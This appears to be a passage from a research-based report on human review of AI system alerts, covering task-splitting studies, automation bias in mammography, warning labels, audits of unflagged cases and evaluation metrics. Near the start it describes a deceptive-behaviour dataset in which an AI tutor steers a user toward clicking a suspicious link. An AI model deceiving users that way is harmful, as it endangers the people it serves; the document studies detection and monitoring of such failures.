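| Deceptive AI behaviour, three datasets | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

Dividing the work seems best suited to factual questions made up of separate searches. For example, a person can look up when a politician took office without knowing the rest of the question. The model passed nearly half of these subtasks to people, but the improvement over unaided people was only two questions out of 20. Human input contributed little to the better result on long stories, because people received only 0.5% of those subtasks.

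The science questions required people to combine several pieces of expert knowledge. On some, the model answered every part with at least 90% confidence and asked for no help, but its final answer was wrong.

The questions about deceptive behaviour failed because the model left out the most important part. In one conversation, an AI tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a suspicious link. The person was supposed to judge whether this behaviour was suspicious, but the model produced ten subtasks about weeds, plants and cats. The paper's main text reports no improvement on these datasets, but its appendix shows that accuracy fell from 57%, 17% and 100% to zero.

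Without the deception questions, the divided procedure got 36 of the remaining 105 right, compared with 34 for unaided people. Better instructions might fix the deception problem, but this version would still have offered almost no overall gain. The paper is also inconsistent about whether people saw the model's answers to the subtasks, so it is impossible to tell whether hiding them would reduce over-reliance.

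### Where the studies disagree about showing answers

Xu and colleagues also tested a display of the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Individual accuracy on the 122 questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. On questions the AI answered correctly, people's accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On those it answered incorrectly, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

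This conflicts with the other studies. Jain and colleagues and Bondi and colleagues found that people were less accurate on the AI's errors after seeing its verdict, and Shi and colleagues found the same when people saw a list of possible answers. Xu and colleagues also describe their result as over-reliance, because people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong. But people who saw the suggestions got no fewer of those questions right than people without help.

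One explanation is that people had little accuracy to lose, because they got only about a fifth of those questions right without help. The raters in the fact-checking study, by contrast, correctly judged more than three-fifths of the cases the AI got wrong. The second suggestion could also be correct when the first was wrong, although people tended to favour the first. Suggestions helped most when they made an answer easier to check, for example by telling people what to look for in a long story. On tedious questions, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion to save effort.

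The best display depends on how many of the AI's errors reviewers would correct unaided. If they would correct many, showing them the AI's answer could make them miss some of those errors. If they would correct almost none, showing a few possible answers may help them get started, although it may be better not to send them the case at all.

### What an alert should contain

For a reviewer who can judge the case, the alert should identify what to check and which part is doubtful, include the relevant source material, and indicate that the system was uncertain. It should hide the system's verdict and reasoning until the reviewer has decided.

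Suppose a language model's answer to a customer gives a company's revenue as €41 million, and a second model flags the figure as possibly wrong. A useful alert might read: "Check the revenue figure. The annual report gives €41 million for the whole group on page 12 and €38 million for continuing operations on page 47." The reviewer can open both pages and decide which figure answers the customer's question.

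The reviewer still has to see the output under review. The raters in the fact-checking study always saw the sentence they were checking, and the best display left out only the AI's opinion of it. A programmer can't correct code without seeing it. But when the output is a judgement, such as a diagnosis or a fraud rating, the system can hide it at first because the reviewer can judge the patient or payment directly.

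Selected sources can mislead too. If the second model had found only page 47, the reviewer might have changed a correct figure. Jain and colleagues ensured that every quotation appeared word for word on a web page, but a quotation could still be irrelevant or untrustworthy. They also let raters see the searches behind the quotations and do their own research. An alert should similarly link to the full document so that the reviewer can look beyond the selected passages.

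Most participants in these studies were crowd workers, and the effect of a display changed as they gained practice. A company should therefore estimate *r* and *h* for each display with its own reviewers, and repeat the estimates once those reviewers have more experience.

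## What reviewers conclude when there is no alert

In the running example, 8,790 of the 10,000 daily outputs raise no alert, and the people who use these outputs have to decide how much to trust them. When a system warns about some cases, the absence of an alert on the others is evidence that they are correct, but people can give this evidence too much or too little weight.

### How far silence should lower suspicion

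Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silent case is wrong:

P(error | silent) = *b*(1 − *s*) / (*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*))

In the running example (*b* = 3%, *s* = 80%, *f* = 10%), this is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.873), so when there is no alert, a reviewer's estimate of the chance of an error should fall from 3% to about 0.7%. If the detector catches only 32% of errors at the same false-alert rate, the estimate should fall only to 2.3%.

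Silent cases have a 0.7% chance of containing an error, well below the 5% at which a review was worthwhile in the earlier example, so reviewers can sensibly leave most of them alone. But some silent cases are riskier than others. Silence multiplies the odds of an error by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), here about 0.22, whatever those odds were before. If a reviewer notices an odd figure and thinks there is an even chance that it is wrong, the lack of an alert should lower that chance to about 18%, which still justifies a check. The chance should fall less if the detector is bad at catching this kind of error.

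The alert threshold affects the reliability of silence as well as alert precision. These are the error rates for the three settings described at the start:

| Threshold | Error rate among alerts | Error rate among silent cases |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.5% | 0.2% |
| As in the example | 20% | 0.7% |
| High | 57% | 1.8% |

When a company raises the alert threshold because reviewers complain about false alerts, the absence of an alert becomes a less reliable sign that the AI system is right. Reviewers who have learned to ignore cases without alerts won't notice this change unless someone tells them.

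### Compliance and reliance

Researchers who study alarms use "compliance" for acting on an alert and "reliance" for not acting when there is no alert. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, which follows work by Meyer, notes that both terms describe observable behaviour, not its cause. A reviewer might skip cases without an alert because she trusts the system or because she has no time. Reliance can also be sensible, unlike over-reliance, which is always a mistake.

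*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* measures reliance and compliance with signal detection theory. Participants first do the task alone, which shows how much evidence they require before they report a problem. They then do it with a system that shows a red or green cue. Reliance is the change in that threshold on cases with a green cue, and compliance is the change on cases with a red one.

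Misses are expected to reduce reliance, and experiments with drivers suggest that false alerts can reduce it too, along with compliance. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies, including one by Wickens and Dixon, in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that gave more false alarms. Other simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. In one of these, drivers benefited from false alarms because those who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard, which means that false alarms had evidently reduced their reliance as well.

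In the paper's study, participants ignored warnings from a system that produced both misses and false alarms, whether its reliability was high or low. Reviewers using a noisy monitoring system may therefore neither act on its alerts nor save time on the cases it doesn't flag. But they would be less likely to overlook an error just because the system missed it.

### Cancers without a computer prompt

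The best-known evidence that people can rely too much on the absence of an alert comes from breast screening. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied a program that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The marks, called prompts, were meant to draw attention to signs of cancer that a reader might overlook.

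A British trial had already tested the program with 50 readers, who each judged 180 cases with and without prompts. On average, the prompts did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that readers who had been unsure about a normal case tended to judge it more accurately with the program's output. They suspected that the absence of prompts had reassured these readers. However, the program had missed only about 16 cancers in the trial, too few to show how such reassurance might affect readers when a cancer was present.

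The researchers assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The program had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong area in 11 and marked nothing in the other 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged these cases with the program's marks. They did not know that the program now missed two-thirds of the cancers instead of about 30%. Nineteen other readers later judged the same cases without the marks.

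| Correct decisions | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers marked in the wrong area | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

Six senior readers examined the cancers again, and the researchers concluded from their judgements that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those cancers, readers with prompts recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without prompts recalled 54%, but this gap depended on only five cancers.

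The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with prompts also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped. That difference could be due to chance, or these readers could have been less inclined to recall women in general. Part of the 25-point gap on unmarked cancers may therefore have a cause other than the tool's failure to mark them.

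Reviewers make an error of omission when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to point it out. One possible cause is complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes as monitoring an automated system too little and so missing its failures. A complacent reader might stop searching an unmarked mammogram too early. Alberdi and colleagues suggest another possibility, that readers saw an abnormality but took the lack of a prompt as a sign that it was harmless. The designers did not intend the program to help with that judgement.

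The percentages are compatible with both explanations, that readers with prompts required more evidence before recalling anyone and that they searched less carefully. These readers wrongly recalled 6% of normal cases without marks, compared with 12% for the other group. If they had only required more evidence, signal detection theory implies that they would still have recalled about 32% of the unmarked cancers. They recalled 21%, so they may also have searched less carefully. This estimate is rough because there were so few cancers and the two groups had different readers.

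Some readers did not notice that the program had become much worse. Of the ten who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful because fewer were distracting. In the trial's sets of 60 cases, only one or two of the unmarked cases had been cancers, compared with nine of the 27 unmarked cases in the new set. The readers' habits may have suited the program they knew, but nothing on the screen showed them that the absence of a prompt had become less reliable.

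### The implied truth effect

The lack of an alert can also mislead people when they can't tell whether anyone has checked the case. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using warnings on false news. Fact-checkers can't examine every headline, so a headline without a warning may be one they verified or one they never examined. The study's Bayesian model combines a person's prior belief in a headline with beliefs about how likely fact-checkers are to have examined it and to make a mistake. In the model, a warning lowers belief in the headline, and the lack of a warning raises it.

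In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the label "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating of false headlines without a label rose from 0.220 to 0.229. This effect is very small, perhaps because the label was easy to overlook.

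The second experiment showed 1,568 people 16 true and 16 false headlines each and asked whether they would consider sharing each one. One group saw no stamps, another saw 12 of the false headlines with a red "FALSE" stamp, and a third also saw 12 of the true ones stamped "TRUE".

| Would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
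| False headlines without a stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines without a stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True headlines stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps alone, people became more willing to share the false headlines that had no stamp. Half of all the headlines were false, but only four of the 20 without a stamp were. People were therefore right to trust unstamped headlines more, but they also extended that trust to the four that were false.

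Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if they reach too few errors. In the second experiment, a stamp reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while the absence of a stamp increased it by 6.4 points. If these effects stayed the same, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the average willingness to share them. However, the effect of a missing stamp might shrink if people knew that fact-checkers examined very few headlines.

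Labels on AI-generated images have a related effect. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,354 people who judged news posts with images. Labels made participants less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-generated images, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and more hesitant about true claims with labelled images. The labels concerned the origin of the image, but participants seem to have treated their presence or absence as evidence about whether the claim was true. A reviewer could make the same mistake by assuming that a privacy filter that raised no alert has also checked an answer's facts.

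The absence of an alert doesn't always have this effect. When other users added short corrections to some posts, people's judgments of the uncorrected posts did not detectably change. Such corrections may not suggest that anyone is checking posts systematically.

### Sixteen seconds for a normal mammogram

All-clear marks can affect how long reviewers spend on an examination. In the AI group of PRAIM, the German screening study, Eisemann and colleagues measured a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged "normal" and 30 seconds for unclassified ones.

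The tag is meant to save radiologists time. In the control group, they found cancer in about one in 4,300 tagged examinations, compared with one in 160 among all women in the study, so their time is usually better spent on other examinations. Mean reading times were 39 seconds with the tag and 67 seconds without it. If the tag caused the whole difference, it would save about 1,200 hours when each of the AI group's 154,891 tagged examinations is read once. The real saving is probably smaller, because normal examinations are easier to read anyway. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group for comparison.

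The shorter reading is also a risk, because radiologists are there partly to catch cancers that the software wrongly tags as normal. Among examinations tagged as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in the AI group and 25 in the control group, which had 107,164 such examinations. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group, 16 more than they did.

A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The figures are also unadjusted, and radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI viewer. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that normal tags "may exploit automation bias" to reduce unnecessary recalls. But in the unadjusted figures, radiologists recalled slightly more of the women with tagged examinations in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000) than in the control group (10.8). If the tags had made radiologists complacent, we would expect fewer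 recalls.

Radiologists would have missed few of the cancers they found if they had relied completely on the tags. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the cancer detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6% higher. This calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because those would appear only later.

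### Separating "checked" from "not checked"

A monitoring system can be silent because it has checked a case and found nothing, because it has not checked the case, or because it could not judge it. Suppose that the system in the running example checks only 8,000 of the 10,000 outputs and that the other 2,000 have the same base rate of errors:

| Status | Outputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
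| Alert | 968 | 192 | 20% |
| Checked, no alert | 7,032 | 48 | 0.7% |
| Not checked | 2,000 | 60 | 3% |

If the display is blank for both checked and unchecked outputs, the error rate among blank cases is 1.2%. A user who knew this figure would trust the checked outputs slightly too little and the unchecked ones far too much. Labeling checked and unchecked outputs differently would fix this.

"Unable to judge" should have its own label because it calls for a different response. An unchecked answer can wait for a check, but if the system could not open the cited document, someone has to find it. In their work on the COMPOSER sepsis model, Shashikumar and colleagues warn that missing data can produce a low risk score and "a false sense of confidence". They expect the model's "indeterminate" label to reduce this risk, and suggest tracking how often it appears each week or month, since a rise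 could mean the model needs adjusting. They tested COMPOSER on stored records, so they did not measure how nurses respond to the label.

The strongest evidence for explicit all-clear marks comes from Pennycook and colleagues. Adding "TRUE" stamps cut from 38.3% to 16.0% the share of participants who thought unstamped headlines had been checked and verified, and the implied truth effect disappeared. This fits the model's prediction, because four of the eight unstamped headlines were false, the same proportion as among all headlines. But participants who saw the "TRUE" stamps were less willing to share unstamped true headlines than those who saw no stamps. All-clear marks can therefore make people too suspicious of cases that nobody has checked.

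An all-clear mark can also make people more likely to overlook errors in the cases that carry it. In the table above, 48 of the 7,032 outputs with such a mark would be wrong, so "Automated check found no problem" is a better label than "verified". PRAIM's radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations tagged as normal, so reviewers can still catch errors in marked cases, but these radiologists were reading every examination.

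### Stating the miss rate and training with misses

A company can tell reviewers how often the monitoring system misses errors, but the choice of figure matters. "The system misses one error in five" sounds alarming and "99.3% of outputs without an alert are right" sounds reassuring, yet both can describe the same system. Someone deciding whether to use an output without an alert needs the second figure. The first is more useful to someone who has already found a suspicious detail and wants to know how much weight to give the lack of an alert. Both figures have to come from audits of cases without alerts, and they go out of date when the system or its cases change.

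There is little direct evidence that stating the miss rate helps. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) had people look for underwater mines in sonar images with the help of a detection system. They told one group, but not the other, that the system's false-alarm rate had changed. People might respond differently to information about misses.

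Training in which some alerts are deliberately withheld would let reviewers experience the system's failures before these cause harm. The trainer could mix in past cases with known errors, suppress the alerts on some of them, and afterwards show reviewers which errors they missed. The evidence for this is indirect. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people noticed more of an automated system's failures when it was less reliable, although they still caught fewer than when they worked without it.

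The mammogram study suggests that feedback would be essential. Its readers examined films containing 20 cancers that the program had missed, and some thought afterwards that it worked as well as before. In their original training, they had seen examples of inappropriate prompts and been told to look at the films before the program's output. Telling people to look first may not be enough unless they also have to record a judgement, as in the judge-first procedure.

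## Measuring whether selective alerting works

A company usually learns whether an output was right only if someone checks it. In the running example, reviewers check 1,210 alerts and find 240 errors. Nobody checks the 8,790 silent cases, so the 60 errors among them go unrecorded, and the monitoring system appears to have caught every error. If the monitoring system got worse and caught only 150 errors, the company would record fewer errors than before and might conclude that its AI had improved.

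Machine learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, using "label" to mean the correct answer for a case. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) links it to verification bias in medicine, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. A test can look more accurate than it is if doctors establish the true diagnosis only for selected patients, such as those who test positive. Customer complaints reveal some errors in cases without an alert, but mostly errors that customers can recognise.

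### Random audits of silent cases

The remedy is to check a random sample of silent cases and let each one represent others that nobody checked. If a silent case had a chance *q* of selection, an error found in it counts as 1/*q* errors:

estimated missed errors = Σ 1/*q*, summed over the errors found in the audit

sensitivity = errors found through alerts / (errors found through alerts + estimated missed errors)

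Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and factors associated with adolescent idiopathic scoliosis in Shanghai, China*, used this method in a school screening programme for scoliosis, a sideways curvature of the spine. The screening combined a manual examination with an AI system that scanned pupils' backs. Of 5,026 pupils, 185 screened positive, and X-rays confirmed scoliosis in 160 of them. The researchers also X-rayed 300 randomly chosen pupils from the 4,841 who had screened negative, and found two more cases.

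Without weighting, the screening appears to have caught 160 of 162 cases, a sensitivity of 98.8%. But each of the two missed cases represents about 16 pupils (4,841/300), so the screening probably missed about 32 cases, which lowers the estimated sensitivity to 83.2%. Finding two cases among 300 pupils is compatible with a true rate from 0.08% to 2.4%, so the sensitivity could be as low as 58% or as high as 98%.

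A larger audit in Uganda still left considerable uncertainty. Rwebembera, Spaziani and colleagues (2026), in *Operational performance of the 2023 World Heart Federation screening criteria*, studied nurses who screened children for rheumatic heart disease with handheld ultrasound, without AI. Specialists re-examined 3,301 of about 10,700 children who had screened negative. Correcting for the children who were not re-examined lowered the estimated sensitivity from 80.3% to 60.0% (95% interval 47% to 74%). The researchers had calculated that they needed 29 children with the disease to achieve a margin of error of 10 percentage points. They found 122, but the margin was about 13 points, partly because each missed case in the sample represented about three children.

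The audit should be random because weighting assumes that the checked cases resemble the unchecked ones. In *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy*, a study of spinal cord compression in the neck, 83% of patients who screened positive had an MRI but only 20% of those who screened negative did. Weighting reduced the estimated share of patients with the condition from 36% to 20%. If doctors tend to scan the patients with the worst symptoms, even the weighted estimate will be too high.

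Weighting also can't represent a type of case that has no chance of being selected. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warned that standard corrections for selection bias often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) combines weighting with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. Such estimates can still be sound if either the selection probabilities or the predictions are right. A random audit is simpler because the company sets the selection probabilities itself.

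### How many silent cases to check

If a company checks 300 silent cases and finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on their error rate is about 1%, by the same calculation as for answered cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). In the running example, that limit allows up to 88 missed errors a day.

The true error rate among silent cases there is 0.7%, so a sample of 300 would contain about two errors on average, and about one such audit in eight would find none. A sample of this size is enough to rule out a disastrous miss rate but not to detect when a moderate one gets worse.

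To detect a doubling from 0.7% to 1.4%, the company would need to check about 1,350 silent cases. It should expect about 9 errors at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If it investigates whenever it finds 15 or more, it will raise a false alarm less than 5% of the time and detect the doubling about 80% of the time. With 300 cases and an equally strict limit on false alarms, it would detect the doubling less than a quarter of the time.

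At three minutes each, 1,350 checks take about 68 hours, which a company could spread over a month by doing 45 a day. Those 1,350 checks are enough only if the company already knows the old rate. If that rate comes from an earlier audit of the same size, each audit needs about 2,600 cases.

Checking more of the suspicious silent cases can find more errors without giving a more precise estimate of the total. Suppose the 1,000 silent cases with the highest scores contain 30 of the 60 errors, and the other 7,790 contain the rest. An audit of 150 cases from each group would find about five errors, compared with two in a simple random sample of 300. Its estimate of the total would be no more precise, because each error found in the second group would count as 52. The extra errors are still useful for finding out what goes wrong.

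A company that samples unevenly has to record each case's chance of selection. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, does this for a model that looks for low-quality content. The model passes some items automatically and sends the rest to reviewers. Pinterest audits a sample of the passed items and stores the audit probability with each result so that it can weight the errors correctly.

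### When following an alert hides the outcome

Sometimes the cases with alerts are the ones missing labels. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, trained models to identify laboratory tests with predictable results, so that an alert could advise doctors not to order them. If a doctor follows the advice, the lab doesn't run the test, so nobody learns whether the model was right. The remaining tests are the ones whose results were hard for the model to predict.

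The researchers simulated this with hospital records and found that the models' AUROCs appeared up to 20% lower than their true value, which could lead a hospital to withdraw a useful tool. The bias can also make a model look better than it is. In artificial data where easy cases were more likely to have labels, the AUROC appeared to be 0.91 when it was actually 0.84.

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of alerts. If the system withholds 5%, each of those cases counts 20 times in the evaluation. This weighting recovered the true AUROC in the simulations, although the estimates became noisier as the withheld share fell. Withholding advice to skip a blood test does little harm, but a hospital could hardly justify withholding a warning about a dangerous drug.

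### What each measure hides

Even with complete labels, no single measure is enough:

| Measure | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the risk–coverage curve | How well confidence ranks answers, across all thresholds | Performance at the threshold in use, the harm from each error, and what happens after abstention |
| Alert precision | How often an alert points to a real error | Errors without an alert |
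| Alerts per reviewer-hour | Workload | Whether the alerts deserve the time |
| Override rate | How often reviewers dismiss alerts | Whether they are right to |
| Share of overrides judged appropriate | How often a dismissal is justified | How many real errors reviewers dismiss |
| Accuracy of system and reviewer together | The quality of the final decisions | The cost of review, and differences between groups |
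| Final outcomes | Whether people are better off | Which part of the system made the difference |

Raising the threshold is an easy way to improve precision, but the system then misses more errors. Workload figures need clear definitions. In *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, Xie, Liu and He (2026) recommend that hospitals measure software alerts separately from bedside alarms because the two have different causes and call for different responses.

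### Problems with the area under the risk–coverage curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve gives a lot of weight to a few confident errors. In the earlier ten-answer ranking, an error at the top adds 0.29 to the area, while one at the bottom adds 0.01. But at a threshold that lets both through, each counts as one missed error. The top error gets extra weight because the curve divides the number of errors by the number of answers given, which is tiny at thresholds too strict for anyone to use.

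Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the missed errors by all cases, whether or not the system answers them. Averaging this rate over all thresholds gives a new measure, AUGRC, which depends only on the model's accuracy *a* and the AUROC of its confidence score:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a* · (1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)²

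In the ten-answer example, an error at the top would add 0.10 and one at the bottom 0.01. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, and switching to AUGRC changed which three scored best on five of the datasets. On CIFAR-10, the old measure gave a better score to a method that was less accurate and ranked its errors less well. The better method scored worse because a few of its 446 errors were highly confident, and those images were ambiguous or mislabelled.

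The area is also hard to compare between systems, because a random ranking has an area equal to the error rate. An area of 0.03 means confidence is useless if the system is wrong 3% of the time, but nearly perfect if it is wrong 20% of the time. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a version that rescales the area relative to those of a random ranking and a perfect one. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also measures how far the error rate is from the target at particular thresholds, which is more useful to a company that has already chosen a target.

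None of these measures, as usually calculated, distinguishes a harmless error from a dangerous one. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, gave each of 15,000 questions its own error cost *L*. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses *L*, and an unnecessary refusal loses *C*. A model should then answer an answerable question only if its chance of being right is at least

(*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*)

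With *C* set at 2, as in the main tests, the required chance is 50% when the penalty for an error is 5 and 86% when it is 20. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% of the answerable questions correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75%. Gemini nevertheless scored higher on the benchmark's measure of usefulness (0.82 compared with 0.73), an advantage that accuracy alone would have hidden. The ranking might differ in a real product, because half the questions called for a refusal, which favours cautious models, and because other language models estimated the penalties.

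The risk–coverage curve also leaves out what happens to cases where the system abstains. In *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, Konuk, Welch and colleagues add the reviewer's errors to the model's at each threshold. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with assessments from about 14 doctors per examination. The combined error rate fell as the model passed its least certain cases to doctors, then rose again when it passed too many. The best share of cases to pass on was higher at hospitals that had supplied no training data, so a threshold chosen at one hospital may not suit another.

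### Judging overrides

A reviewer can have a high share of appropriate overrides and still dismiss most of the real errors. Suppose that 20 of 100 alerts are true and two reviewers each override 80. The first overrides exactly the 80 false alerts. The second picks at random, without reading the alerts, and overrides 64 false ones and 16 true ones. Experts would judge 80% of the second reviewer's overrides appropriate, even though this reviewer dismissed 16 of the 20 real errors.

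Evaluators should therefore compare the share of overrides that are appropriate with the share of alerts that are false, which is also 80% here. A better measure is the share of true alerts that reviewers override, which is 0% for the first reviewer and 80% for the second. To estimate it, experts need to judge a random sample of both accepted and overridden alerts, preferably without knowing what the reviewer did. In medicine, they should also allow for true alerts that a doctor can reasonably override, such as one about a drug interaction the doctor is already monitoring.

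### Comparing the team with the better of its members

Evaluations often report that people did better with AI than without it. This doesn't show that the combination is worthwhile, because the AI might do better still on its own. In the study of knee scans that Campagner and colleagues examined, clinicians were slightly more accurate with AI advice than without it, but less accurate than the AI alone.

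Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, use the stricter standard, under which the team must make fewer errors than both the person alone and the AI alone. They note that a team can pass this test with a negligible gain, after a lot of extra work, or while still making many errors. It can also pass overall but fail for a particular group of patients. An evaluation should therefore report the size of the gain, the time it took and the results for each important group.

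When reviewers can't examine every case, the company should also compare selective alerting with the same number of random reviews, because the difference in results is the benefit of choosing the cases well. In the earlier example, reviewing the 400 most suspicious outputs reduced errors by a net 107.5. If the same reviewers checked 400 random outputs with the same skill, they would see only 12 errors. They would correct about 10 of them but make about 19 right answers wrong, so the review would add more errors than it removed.

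### How study designs can mislead

A retrospective simulation applies the system to stored cases. It is cheap and lets researchers test many thresholds, but the result depends on which cases they include. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested deliberately flawed selections. When the women with cancer were 55 or younger and the women without it were older, the estimated false-positive rate rose by 95% to 160%.

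Stored records often lack labels for cases without an alert as well. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, found that only seven had checked women with negative screening results against a cancer registry, which would reveal missed cancers. Three simulations had not fixed the AI's threshold in advance, so their results may reflect a threshold that happened to suit their data.

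A model can perform worse in live use than in tests on stored data. In its stored-data tests, Pinterest's model missed 8.7% of low-quality items while automatically passing 46.9% of all items. In live use, it missed an estimated 13.2% while passing 42.0%, though the two sets of items may have differed.

In silent running, the system scores current cases but nobody sees its alerts. Pinterest did this for three weeks before its model affected any decisions. Silent running reveals problems with live data, but not how people will respond. For example, a sepsis model could appear accurate because it flags the right patients, but its alerts would be useless if doctors were already treating them.

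A before-and-after study compares results before and after alerts are introduced, so anything else that changes at the same time can distort the comparison. At the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, one infection-control alert surged in April 2023, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. If the clinic had redesigned the alert that month, researchers using a before-and-after study would probably have attributed the surge to the redesign. A control group that keeps the old alert would avoid this mistake.

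Randomised trials provide such a group, but they can still measure the wrong outcome. The near-hard-stop alert for warfarin was a success if judged only by dropped orders, but the researchers ended the trial early because of delayed treatment. Trials can also underestimate a benefit if the same doctors treat both groups and apply what they learn from the alerts to everyone. Randomising whole wards or clinics reduces this problem but requires more patients.

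Trials of final outcomes need to be large. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 4,100 septic patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in deaths estimated for COMPOSER, from 11.4% to 9.5%. Enrolling them all would take about three years at the rate the two hospitals treated such patients, and the model might be out of date by then.

### Keeping the system accurate

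A monitoring system can get worse even if its software doesn't change. The questions customers ask may shift, a hospital may start treating sicker patients, or a new version of the AI system may make different mistakes. The scores then no longer mean what they did when the company chose its threshold.

The number of alerts is the quickest sign of such a change because counting them requires no labels. If the AI system's error rate in the running example doubled from 3% to 6%, daily alerts would rise from 1,210 to about 1,420. Chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 65, so the company could notice within a day. A rising abstention rate, such as a growing share of indeterminate results from COMPOSER, can also be an early sign.

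Alert counts are a poor measure of missed errors. If the monitoring system's sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, missed errors would double from 60 to 120 a day, while alerts would fall only from 1,210 to 1,150. That drop is within the normal daily range, and people might mistake a lasting drop for an improvement. Only an audit of cases that raised no alert would reveal the problem.

Gao and colleagues found that regular retraining can help, using six months of Pinterest's data. They set each model to pass half of the items automatically. A model that never changed missed an average of 21.7% of low-quality items. Monthly retraining on a representative random sample reduced this to 17.7%, and adding recent and borderline cases in controlled amounts reduced it to 13.3%. The retrained models had also seen more data, so the gap doesn't measure drift alone. Retraining on the model's known errors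 did far worse, with 71.9% missed in the final month, probably because those errors weren't representative of all errors.

Alerts based on fixed rules need maintenance too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a review of about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, excluding those for drug interactions and allergies. Eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides in the first half of 2023. Eight had been firing at a steady rate, and the rate for the other three had risen sharply.

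A panel of more than 30 clinicians, managers and technical staff discussed why people overrode the eight steady alerts. One was meant to prompt nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. Older diagnoses in a patient's record, such as depression, triggered it even if the patient was in hospital for another reason, and nurses overrode it 98% of the time. Four others existed to satisfy regulations, so the hospital couldn't simply switch them off.

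The infection-control alert that surged in April was one of the three that had increased. Alert counts revealed the surge, but technical staff found no fault in the alert's logic, and only interviews with the people who used it revealed the link to the masking policy. The alert had originally helped infection-control staff monitor patients, but the clinic had later changed it to interrupt nurses and doctors.

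Such reviews can reduce interruptions without making people much more responsive, as happened at the children's hospital that switched off irrelevant drug interaction alerts. Retiring an alert also means that nobody will check the cases it used to flag unless the hospital includes them in its random audits.
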